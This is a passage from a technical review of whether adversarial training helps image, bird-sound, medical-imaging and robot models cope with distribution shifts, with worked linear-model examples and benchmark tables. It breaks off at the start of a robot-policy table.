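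None of the models in the published breakdown by distortion used adversarial training, so LAION-C doesn't show whether it helps. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* is more relevant because it covers adversarial fine-tuning of 40 pretrained networks on six datasets. The networks were then tested on clean pictures, three types of pixel attack and common corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, which seems to conflict with the vision transformer's lead in OODRobustBench. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because the guide compares accuracy and the transformer's lead was in distance above a line. All the guide's shifts are artificial, so it doesn't show how the networks handle natural ones.

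More realistic changes still cause errors. Recent classifiers averaged 22.6% accuracy on scenes that Sivakumar and colleagues generated from captions after three edits, compared with 27.1% on ImageNet-A's deliberately difficult photographs of the same classes. Different networks also shared weaknesses. Six classifiers often agreed on which edit made a picture hardest, most often the addition of a hot-air balloon. Three further models were 11.9 points less accurate on those balloon pictures than on other edits of the same originals.

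Taori and colleagues' result about artificial robustness has held up reasonably well. For example, neither adversarial training nor augmentation for shift helped on the generated scenes. The exceptions, which are narrower than a general gain in robustness, are the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R and methods such as pyramid training that also raise clean accuracy.

Their result about data is out of date. In 2020, training on a thousand times more pictures added a point or two, and they expected further progress to need new algorithms. Broad pretraining has since helped far more, as DINOv3's large lead over the pyramid model on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R shows. It is harder to say how much of this gain comes from robustness to unfamiliar conditions and how much from having seen more conditions in training. On LAION-C, the ViT-B pretrained on two billion web pictures scored almost 11 points below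 the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their clean accuracy was the same. The web-trained model cuts pictures into coarser patches, which may account for some of the difference, but its much larger training set did not make up for it.

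## How adversarial training changes reliance on backgrounds

ObjectNet was one of the natural shifts on which Taori and colleagues found no consistent gain from adversarial training. Its household objects appear in unusual places, which penalises networks that use the surroundings as a clue. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training often encourages networks to use such clues. If a model relies on the background as well as the object, an attacker has to divide the perturbation budget between them instead of using all of it on the object.

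### The adversarial loss of a linear model

Moayeri and colleagues work this out for linear regression. The target is

y = θ*·x + w

where x holds the features, which follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and w is independent noise with standard deviation σ_w. The true weights θ* are zero on every spurious feature, so a spurious feature adds no information about y once the core features are known. The model predicts θ·x, and the attacker may add any δ whose l-p length is at most ε:

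adversarial loss = average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (y − θ·(x + δ))² ]

For a linear model this maximum has an exact formula, so PGD is unnecessary:

adversarial loss = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

- σ_θ is the model's typical error on unaltered data, with σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ_w². It is smallest when θ = θ*.
- ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest that an attack can move the prediction. The norm q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. Against l-2 attacks it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and against l-infinity attacks it is the sum of their absolute values. Against l-1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, it is the largest single weight.
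- c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average size of a Gaussian error divided by its standard deviation, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36.

The attacker's best move is always to push the prediction further from the truth, which turns an error of size |r| into |r| + ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring and averaging this gives σ_θ² + 2c₁σ_θ·ε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q², which rearranges to the formula. Setting c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0 gives Mehrabi and colleagues' formula for a Wasserstein adversary, who can move some examples further than others.

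With ε = 0, only σ_θ matters, and the best model ignores the spurious features. With a larger ε, the best model has a smaller norm, which somewhat increases its error on ordinary data.

### Splitting the weight between two features

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, which are always equal in the training data, and y is the core feature plus noise. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical predictions and the same σ_θ. Only the norm differs:

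| Attack | Norm in the penalty | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 |
| l-1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | Sum of weights | 1 | 1 |

With σ_w and ε both at 0.1, splitting the weight between the two features, from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), lowers the adversarial loss from 0.036 to 0.026 under l-2 attacks and to 0.020 under l-1 attacks. An l-2 attacker can shift the prediction by 0.1 when all the weight is on the core feature. When the weight is split, the best l-2 attack moves each feature by 0.071, which shifts the prediction by 0.071. Splitting the weight gives no protection against an l-infinity attacker, who can move both features by 0.1 at once.

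The model with the split weights does worse when the two features are no longer correlated. Suppose both features have variance 1 and are independent in some new place. The model with weights (1, 0) still has a mean squared error of 0.01, while the model with the split weights has 0.51, about half the variance of the target.

The effect also occurs when the correlation is imperfect. With a correlation of 0.9 and an l-2 radius of 0.44, the best weights are about 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the correlated one. The model starts using the correlated feature, which adds no information to the core one, and its squared error on ordinary data rises from 0.010 to 0.025.

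Moayeri and colleagues simulated a model with two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack radius under both l-2 and l-1 attacks. Under l-1 attacks, this share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which would be 60% here, because making the weights equal keeps the largest one small.

### When l-infinity training also favours the background

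The table above gives both features the same scale. If the spurious feature is instead always three times the core one, a weight of 0.33 on it predicts as well as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and using it reduces the sum of the weights from 1 to 0.33. The attacker can still move each feature by only ε, which is now a third as large relative to the spurious feature's range. L-infinity training therefore moves all the weight to the spurious feature.

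For one core and one spurious feature, the formula gives an exact condition. L-infinity training uses the spurious feature only if

correlation × (scale of spurious feature / scale of core feature) > 1

where a feature's scale is its standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.9, the spurious feature must vary at least 1.11 times as widely as the core one. In Moayeri and colleagues' simulations, reliance under l-infinity attacks likewise grew with the scale of the spurious features and with the radius.

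A feature's scale in a photograph is roughly the size of the change needed to turn one version of it into another. Changing each pixel's brightness by a few steps will not turn a meadow into a lake, but it may disguise the markings that distinguish two breeds of dog. Adversarial training also favoured the feature that was harder to change in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, but there that feature also predicted the label well.

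Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is limited because it assumes unlimited data and puts core and spurious features in separate parts of the input. The second assumption suits backgrounds better than features such as an object's colour, which can be spurious even though it is part of the object.

### Twenty ResNets and their backgrounds

To test the theory on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues took 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers from a public collection, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. Each architecture had five models trained at l-2 radii from 0.25 to 5 and five at l-infinity radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The ResNet-50s' clean accuracy fell from 75.8% with standard training to 56.1% at the largest l-2 radius and 54.5% at the largest l-infinity radius.

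ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a random class. The background gap is how much accuracy a model loses going from the first version to the second. Nine of the ten l-2 models had a larger gap than the standard network of the same design, compared with five of the ten l-infinity models. The ResNet-50 with l-2 radius 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

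Waterbirds is a two-class test made of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water, while half the birds in the test set appear on the wrong background. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which kept the features from the original training. All ten l-2 models and six of the ten l-infinity models lost more accuracy than the standard networks when the background was wrong. In both tests, the drop in accuracy grew almost steadily with the radius.

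Two further tests add noise either to the object or to its surroundings and compare the drops in accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, networks trained at larger radii under either norm were less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise on the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 classes, only l-2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are many classes, because a small change is enough to make a background fit some other class. This explanation fits their condition, but it remains a guess because they did not measure the scale.

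The l-2 results also held for a wider ResNet-50 and for five other network designs. But some of the wide l-infinity networks relied on spurious features less than the standard network did. The theory can't explain this, because in its linear setting standard training already gives spurious features zero weight, which adversarial training can't reduce further.

### An independent check with edited photographs

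*ImageNet-E* (2023) describes a test built from 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals. An image generator redraws the background, or changes the animal's size, position or direction, while the rest of the picture stays as close to the original as possible. An l-2 adversarially trained ResNet-50 started from a lower accuracy on the originals, 82.0% against 92.7%, and still lost more points under most of the edits:

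| Edit | Points lost, standard | Points lost, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer background | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Busier background | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Background designed to mislead | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 25.5 |
| Small animal moved | 26.5 | 32.5 |
| Animal rotated | 25.1 | 32.0 |

The results with random and misleading backgrounds agree with those of Moayeri and colleagues. However, the adversarially trained network lost just as much extra accuracy when the animal turned or moved. Greater reliance on backgrounds might explain part of that, since the surroundings matter more when the animal is small or oddly placed, but rotation also changes how the animal looks. The network seems more fragile in general, and its reliance on the background may be only one reason.

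### ObjectNet and the problem of lower clean accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues compare ObjectNet with ImageNet-C to get evidence from unedited photographs. ImageNet-C adds blur and noise, which degrade an object and its background together, so the background still matches the object. ObjectNet shows objects against backgrounds that don't match them. If adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, it should harm accuracy more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-C.

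They divided each model's accuracy on each test by its clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C the ratio stayed roughly constant across models, so accuracy on corrupted pictures fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy. On ObjectNet the ratio was lower for adversarially trained models. Their version of ImageNet-C left out the weather corruptions, including fog, on which adversarial training had done badly in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

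A falling ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because less accurate networks have lower ratios on ObjectNet even with standard training. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) gives figures for 55 models, which allow a comparison at equal clean accuracy. The adversarially trained models below used an l-infinity radius of 4/255. Figures are accuracy in per cent, except for mCE:

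| Network | Training | Clean | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.1 | 84.7 | 9.1 | 40.3 |
| VGG-19 | Standard | 72.2 | 88.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 72.4 | 75.6 | 13.0 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.9 | 76.7 | 17.9 | 35.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Adversarial | 76.1 | 63.5 | 15.8 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet from 17.9% to 9.1%, and the ratio of its ObjectNet accuracy to its clean accuracy fell from 24% to 14%. But a standard VGG-19 scored almost the same on ObjectNet as an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with nearly the same clean accuracy. At about 76% clean accuracy, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S scored two points lower on ObjectNet than the standard ResNet-50. Much of the decline on ObjectNet therefore comes with the loss of clean accuracy, and adversarial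 training itself seems to lower ObjectNet accuracy by a further zero to two points.

The contrast between the two kinds of shift remains after this correction. At equal clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks did much better than the standard ones on corruptions and on ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, but no better on ObjectNet. This is only a rough comparison because the networks differ in design, but it suggests that a network can rely less on texture and more on surroundings at the same time. Small pixel changes can easily disturb a fine texture such as fur but hardly affect the broad layout of a scene.

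Moayeri and colleagues also treat ObjectNet as a shift in spurious features alone, although it varies the viewpoint too. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-V, which tests unusual viewpoints, fell from 12.5% to 7.5% with adversarial training, so viewpoint could explain part of the ObjectNet result. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that cropping ObjectNet pictures to the object consistently raised accuracy, which suggests that the surroundings lower it. But it also reports that people find many of the pictures hard to recognise. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, which use pasted backgrounds, provide better evidence for the claim about backgrounds.

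### A second theory, in which reliance can fall

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, start from a setting where standard training already uses spurious features. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is centred on μ₁y. The spurious feature is centred on μ₂y in a share ζ of the training examples and on −μ₂y in the rest. Both features are noisy, so the core feature alone cannot always identify the label, and even the best classifier for the training data also uses the spurious feature.

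Two quantities decide how much it does so. One is the strength of the correlation, ζ. The other is each feature's separability, m = μ²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A high separability means that the feature's two clusters hardly overlap. If τ is the trust that the classifier places in the spurious feature, with τ = 0 for none, its accuracy is

Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

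with a plus sign for examples where the spurious feature matches the label and a minus sign for the others. With m₁ = m₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.95, the best τ for the training data is about 0.76. The classifier is then right on 92% of matching examples and 58% of the others. Using the core feature alone would give 84% on both.

Real adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes after every update. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage proxy:

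1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean data.
2. Move every training example once, by the allowed change that hurts this classifier most.
3. Fit a second classifier to the moved examples, and test it on clean data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

For a linear classifier, the second step moves all examples with the same label by the same amount. An l-infinity attack moves both features by ε, while an l-2 attack moves each in proportion to its weight.

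Three worked examples show how the outcome can go either way. They use noise with a standard deviation of 1, an l-infinity radius of 0.2 and least-squares classifiers, which are simpler than the optimal ones in the paper. The l-2 radius is √2 times larger, an adjustment Wang, Pan and Wang also make, so that both attacks can have the same overall length. Accuracies on the balanced test are in per cent:

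| Matching in training (ζ) | μ₁ | μ₂ | Clean training | l-infinity | l-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 59.3 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.0 |

In the first row, the spurious feature agrees with the label 70% of the time and disagrees 30% of the time, so its average signal for the correct label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1 for the core feature. The l-infinity attack reduces each signal by 0.2. This halves the spurious signal but removes only a fifth of the core signal, so the second classifier relies less on the spurious feature. In the second row, the spurious signal is 1.8 and the attack removes only a ninth of it, so reliance on the spurious feature rises. Reliance also rises under the l-2 attack in the first row, because that attack mostly changes the core feature, which has the larger weight.

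Wang, Pan and Wang find the same regimes. When the correlation is moderate, l-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation is very strong, they do so only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature is easier to separate, both l-infinity and l-2 perturbations increase reliance on it. Wang, Pan and Wang find no consistent region in which l-2 perturbations help.

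This was checked by simulation, first with the two-stage proxy and then with ordinary adversarial training, which renews the attack at every step. The patterns were similar. The simulations matter because the printed formula for accuracy after the attack appears to lack a factor of one half and can give values above 100%.

All the experiments use linear classifiers on synthetic Gaussian data with one core and one spurious feature, rather than photographs. Wang, Pan and Wang concede that separability is difficult to measure in real data. Their theoretical maps also use a radius of only 0.01, which would change accuracy by less than a tenth of a point in the examples above.

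There is a further difficulty with the role they give to separability. They keep the noise fixed, so a feature with a larger μ is both easier to separate and harder for the attacker to change. These are different properties. Multiplying a feature and its noise by three leaves its separability unchanged but makes an attack of fixed size a third as effective. With least-squares classifiers, the noise level drops out, and l-infinity perturbations raise reliance if

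(2ζ − 1) × μ₂/μ₁ > 1

The factor 2ζ − 1 is the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, and μ₂/μ₁ is the relative scale of the two features. The condition is the same as in Moayeri and colleagues' linear model, so scale may explain much of the effect that Wang, Pan and Wang attribute to separability.

### What a developer can expect

Both theories imply that l-2 training is a poor choice when backgrounds will change in deployment, and the ResNet tests support this. Across ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, l-2 training increased the loss from a wrong background in 19 of 20 comparisons. L-infinity training increased it in 11 of 20, close to chance, as one might expect if its effect depends on the data.

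The risk that l-infinity training will increase reliance on a background is greatest when the background almost always accompanies a label and is large and obvious in the picture, as with wading birds photographed only on open water. The risk is lower when the same objects appear in many settings, and l-infinity training might then even reduce reliance on the background. Nobody has yet confirmed Wang, Pan and Wang's prediction on photographs by varying the correlation and the scale. A developer can't calculate the condition for a real dataset, but can paste objects onto mismatched backgrounds and measure the loss at each radius.

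Accuracy under attack would not reveal the problem and could hide it. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that five classes were usually greener and the other five usually redder, then trained networks in the standard way. The tint improved accuracy on clean test pictures with the same pattern, and by up to four times as much under attack. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its range, about 64 brightness steps, which an attack limited to eight steps cannot undo. A network can therefore score well on an adversarial test because it relies on a spurious feature, provided the test data contain the same correlation.

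Greater reliance on backgrounds may do no harm if they will stay the same in use, as with a fixed camera above a conveyor belt. If they will change, varying them in training is more direct than adversarial training. *ImageNet-E* reports an experiment that randomly replaced the backgrounds in the 8,781 ImageNet training pictures that have object outlines. ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0%, and its average accuracy on the edited animal photographs rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. These gains are small, but the method needs no adversarial search.

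## Bird recordings and medical images

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs of everyday things, but sound recordings and medical images also change between training and use. Two recent studies applied adversarial training to them. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks to identify birds by sound and found that adversarial training raised average accuracy under shift. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, examined which patterns medical image classifiers rely on and whether those patterns survive noise, blur and similar damage. Adversarial training raised average accuracy under shift on four of their five datasets, but it did not do so when other researchers tested medical classifiers at new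 hospitals.

### From single birds to whole soundscapes

Heinrich and colleagues used BirdSet, a benchmark whose training recordings come from the public collection Xeno-Canto and usually contain one clearly recorded bird. The test recordings come from fixed sensors that pick up background noise and several species at once. There are seven test sets, with 21 to 132 species each. Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate network for each test set, using only the species in that set, so unfamiliar species cannot explain the errors.

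To estimate the size of the shift, they ran five-second clips through Perch v2, another sound-recognition network, which turns each clip into a list of numbers. For each species, they calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists in the training clips (1) and the test clips (2), and then the Fréchet distance:

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[ Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ ]

If each clip had only one number, this would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For normal distributions, it equals the Wasserstein distance that Sinha and colleagues use. The estimate for a test set is the average over all species with at least 20 clips on each side, so it doesn't measure changes in how common each species is.

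### Attacking the output or the internal representation

Heinrich and colleagues tested two networks with about 88 million parameters each. Both receive each clip as a spectrogram, an image that shows time on one axis, pitch on the other, and loudness as brightness. ConvNeXt-B is an ordinary convolutional classifier. AudioProtoPNet uses the same convolutional layers but compares parts of the spectrogram with 20 learned examples per species, so a biologist can check which sounds led to an answer.

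Both forms of adversarial training change the spectrogram, but they search for different changes:

- The output attack looks for the change that most raises the classification loss.
- The internal attack looks for the change that most alters the network's internal representation, whatever happens to the answer. This representation has 8 × 19 = 152 positions, each with a vector z. The attack maximises the average over positions of 1 − max(0, cos(z, z′)), where z′ is the vector after the change. The value is 0 if no vector changes direction and 1 if all of them turn by at least a right angle.

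Perceptual adversarial training also measures changes inside a network, but it uses them to limit its search, whereas the internal attack searches for inputs that produce them. The internal attack also differs from RLAT and from latent adversarial training of language models because it changes the internal representation only by changing the input.

The rest of the training is the same for both. It builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's answers to the clean and the attacked input, and adds small harmful changes v to the network's weights:

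minimise over θ: maximum over v of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + δ), f(x)) ]

Here f is the network with its weights moved from θ to θ + v. Each layer's weights may move by at most 0.5% of their overall size. To save time, only one gradient step is used to find δ. Heinrich and colleagues used an eighth set of recordings, from a nature reserve in the eastern United States, to choose an l-infinity radius of 0.1, which is a tenth of the standard deviation of the spectrogram values.

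### Gains across seven test sets

The score is mean average precision. For each species, the network ranks all clips by its confidence that the species is present. If the species occurs in two clips, which rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. The final score is the mean over species:

| Test recordings | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt, standard | ConvNeXt, internal | ConvNeXt, output | AudioProtoPNet, standard | AudioProtoPNet, internal | AudioProtoPNet, output |
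|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 10,925 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Europe | 8,724 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods, New York | 7,945 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
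| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mean | – | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

On average, output attacks helped more than internal ones with both networks. The gains came on top of extensive data augmentation, since standard training already mixed in background noise, masked parts of the spectrogram and blended recordings of different birds. Each figure comes from the training run with the lowest validation loss out of five and has no measure of spread, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

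The declines are larger by another measure, the share of clips in which the top-ranked species was present. For ConvNeXt with output attacks, this share fell from 38% to 33% in Hawaii and from 61% to 53% in the High Sierra, the two places with the smallest estimated shift. It rose from 50% to 59% in the Amazon.

Heinrich and colleagues report that larger shifts tended to go with larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.75 for internal attacks and 0.43 for output attacks. With only seven test sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so this is weak evidence at most. Sapsucker Woods had one of the largest gains despite a fairly small shift, while the European recordings had the third-largest shift and hardly gained.

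All the test sets are shifted from the training data. Heinrich and colleagues call these results "clean" because the recordings contain no adversarial perturbations. They give no scores for held-out Xeno-Canto recordings, so the effect of adversarial training on unshifted data is unknown.

### How much the attacks contribute

Heinrich and colleagues suggest that output attacks help more because they act directly on the boundaries between species, but leave a full explanation to later work. Internal attacks may help less because part of the perturbation changes features that the final layer hardly uses.

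Much of the gain may have causes other than the altered spectrograms. On the recordings used to choose the radius, standard ConvNeXt scored 0.47. Training with internal attacks raised this to 0.54 both at the chosen radius of 0.1 and at 0.001, yet an internal attack of size 0.001 has almost no effect on a standard network's score, even with ten steps. The small changes to the weights are a more likely cause, since they were designed to improve performance on new data. The penalty for inconsistent answers could also contribute. Heinrich and colleagues could have settled the question by training a network with the weight changes alone, but they did not. Output attacks do seem to bring a further gain, because training with them at a radius of 0.1 gave scores 0.02 higher than training with internal attacks for both networks.

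The networks did better on field recordings without becoming resistant to strong attacks. Ten-step output attacks at a radius of 0.05, half the training radius, cut every network's score by more than 80%. Against internal attacks of the same size, AudioProtoPNet kept nearly two thirds of its score after training on output attacks, but less than a third after training on internal attacks, even though training on internal attacks seems designed for this purpose.

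### Features that a tiny change can reverse

Mouton and colleagues study a possible reason for such gains in medical images. They define a feature as any pattern in the input that correlates with the label. A feature is robust if it still indicates the same class after a small adversarial change, and non-robust if such a change can make it indicate another class. Non-robust features usually look like noise to people but can be useful for prediction. They differ from spurious features, such as the grass behind a cow, because spurious features may be large and hard to change.

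To find out how useful each kind is, Mouton and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on each dataset. The first used all features and came from standard training. The second relied mainly on robust features, because TRADES, with ten-step PGD at a radius of 4/255, penalised it for changing its answer under attack. The third could learn only from non-robust features, thanks to a method that Ilyas and colleagues had introduced in 2019:

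1. Take every training picture that the standard network classifies correctly, and pick a class for it at random.
2. Use 100 steps of PGD, within the same radius, to make the network predict the random class.
3. Label the altered picture with that class and train a new network on these pictures.
4. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Suppose the method makes tiny changes to a chest X-ray with pneumonia until the network classifies it as normal, then labels it "normal". A radiologist would still see pneumonia. Because the new labels are random, only the tiny changes predict them, not the visible signs of disease. If a new network trained on such images then recognises pneumonia in ordinary X-rays, it must have learned to do so from those changes.

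### Accuracy on clean and corrupted medical images

The tests used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, at 32 by 32 pixels. The corrupted versions come from MedMNIST-C, which Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built for 12 datasets and nine kinds of imaging. They chose the corruptions separately for each dataset, to imitate faults that occur when a machine takes or processes that kind of image. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, in per cent. A dash marks a value that Mouton and colleagues show only in a chart:

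| Dataset | All features | Robust | Non-robust only | All features, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9 | 72.6 | – | 27.7 | 60.9 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | – | 83.7 | 81.6 | – | – |
| OrganSMNIST (CT slices) | – | 73.7 | – | – | – |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | – | 74.8 | – | – | – |

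Non-robust features alone gave accuracy well above chance (11% on PathMNIST, for example) on all five clean test sets. Networks that relied mainly on robust features lost 2 to 12 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training. On the corrupted images, they gained 8 to 33 points on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. With standard training, the OctMNIST network did barely better than guessing among its four classes.

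The most informative case is PneumoniaMNIST, where the network with only non-robust features still did well on corrupted X-rays. On the other datasets, its accuracy fell almost to chance. A pattern that an attacker can reverse with a tailored change may survive ordinary blur or noise. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task are like this, because independent noise mostly averages out. Adversarial training therefore helps only if the shift destroys the non-robust features, which it may not do even if an attack can.

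Mouton and colleagues did not test an important alternative, training on corrupted images, and they acknowledge that data augmentation might narrow the gap. *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* reports that augmentation can help. Applying each of five kinds of perturbation to a tenth of the training images lowered error rates on images with several perturbations at once for PneumoniaMNIST and, to a lesser extent, for breast ultrasound. However, the developers had specified these perturbations in advance.

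The two approaches can also be combined. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, trained networks on attacked images, with a penalty like AugMix's for inconsistent answers to the clean, augmented and attacked versions. They report better resistance to attacks and better performance under changed contrast on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound, with high accuracy on clean images. Here too, the training included changes in contrast.

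### New hospitals

Corruptions made by software may not resemble the differences between hospitals, which use different scanners and stains and treat different patients. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a fifth. Half of the training loss came from PGD attacks with a radius of 2/255. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained networks to identify cancer subtypes on slides from a public American collection and tested them on patients from Aachen and Bern. Their measure is AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

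| Task and test site | Measure | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection, the four training hospitals | Accuracy (%) | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| Tumour detection, fifth hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| Kidney cancer subtype, Aachen | AUROC | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| Stomach cancer subtype, Bern | AUROC | 0.782 | 0.754 |

Adversarial training did not improve accuracy at any new site. In tumour detection, accuracy fell by 3.9 points from the familiar hospitals to the new one with either kind of training. The two-point deficit at the fifth hospital is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. Adversarial training did improve security. Under a strong attack on the fifth hospital's images, the adversarially trained network was 61% accurate and the standard one 0.1%.

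Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found much the same with chest X-rays. They used separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures, as AdvProp does, and tested on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. Adversarial training roughly matched standard training but was slightly worse at detecting some conditions, such as an enlarged heart. However, it made the network easier to check. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most influenced its answers at 2.69 out of 5 for usefulness in finding the disease, and rated the standard network's maps at 0.57.

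### When the lost accuracy is worth it

For two of the medical datasets, one can calculate how common corruption must be before adversarial training pays. On PathMNIST it costs 12.5 points on clean images and gains 20.9 on corrupted ones. If a share s of the images is corrupted, the robust network is more accurate overall when

20.9 × s > 12.5 × (1 − s)

which means that s must exceed about 37%. For OctMNIST, the figure is 24%. A clinic whose scanner rarely produces a bad image would be better off with standard training, especially as Mouton and colleagues put the computing cost of adversarial training at about ten times as much.

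Bird monitoring is a better case for adversarial training. In deployment, all the recordings come from field sensors, so s is close to 100%, and lower accuracy on clear recordings of single birds would hardly matter. For the tumour detector, no value of s would favour adversarial training, because standard training gave higher average accuracy at both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

The size of the shift alone does not reliably indicate whether adversarial training will help, as the European bird recordings illustrate. A developer can learn more by testing an ordinary network on a small labelled sample from the new site. If its accuracy falls only from 97.5% to 93.6%, as in tumour detection, there is little lost accuracy for adversarial training to recover.

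## Robot policies under changed light, camera and instructions

A robot's mistakes accumulate, unlike those of an image classifier. Each movement changes what the robot's cameras record next, so a small error can take the arm somewhere its training data never covered.

Early attempts to use adversarial training on robots went badly. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, trained controllers for a mobile robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. Standard training gave the best behaviour in the real world, although an attacker could make those controllers crash the robot. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) followed up in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, testing 456 models on driving, navigation and gesture recognition. The driving networks learned from recordings made in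 summer and winter, then steered a car in a simulator. Larger networks and vision transformers coped better with adversarial training, but the accuracy lost still outweighed the robustness gained by an order of magnitude. No adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night conditions, which were absent from training.

Those driving networks had at most 7.7 million parameters. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, one of the best known, has 7 billion parameters.

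### High scores that depend on the camera

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. By 2025 several models succeeded more than 90% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models after changing one thing at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the light, the background textures, the image noise or the layout of objects. Success rates for some of them, in per cent, were:

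| Model | Original | Camera | Start pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
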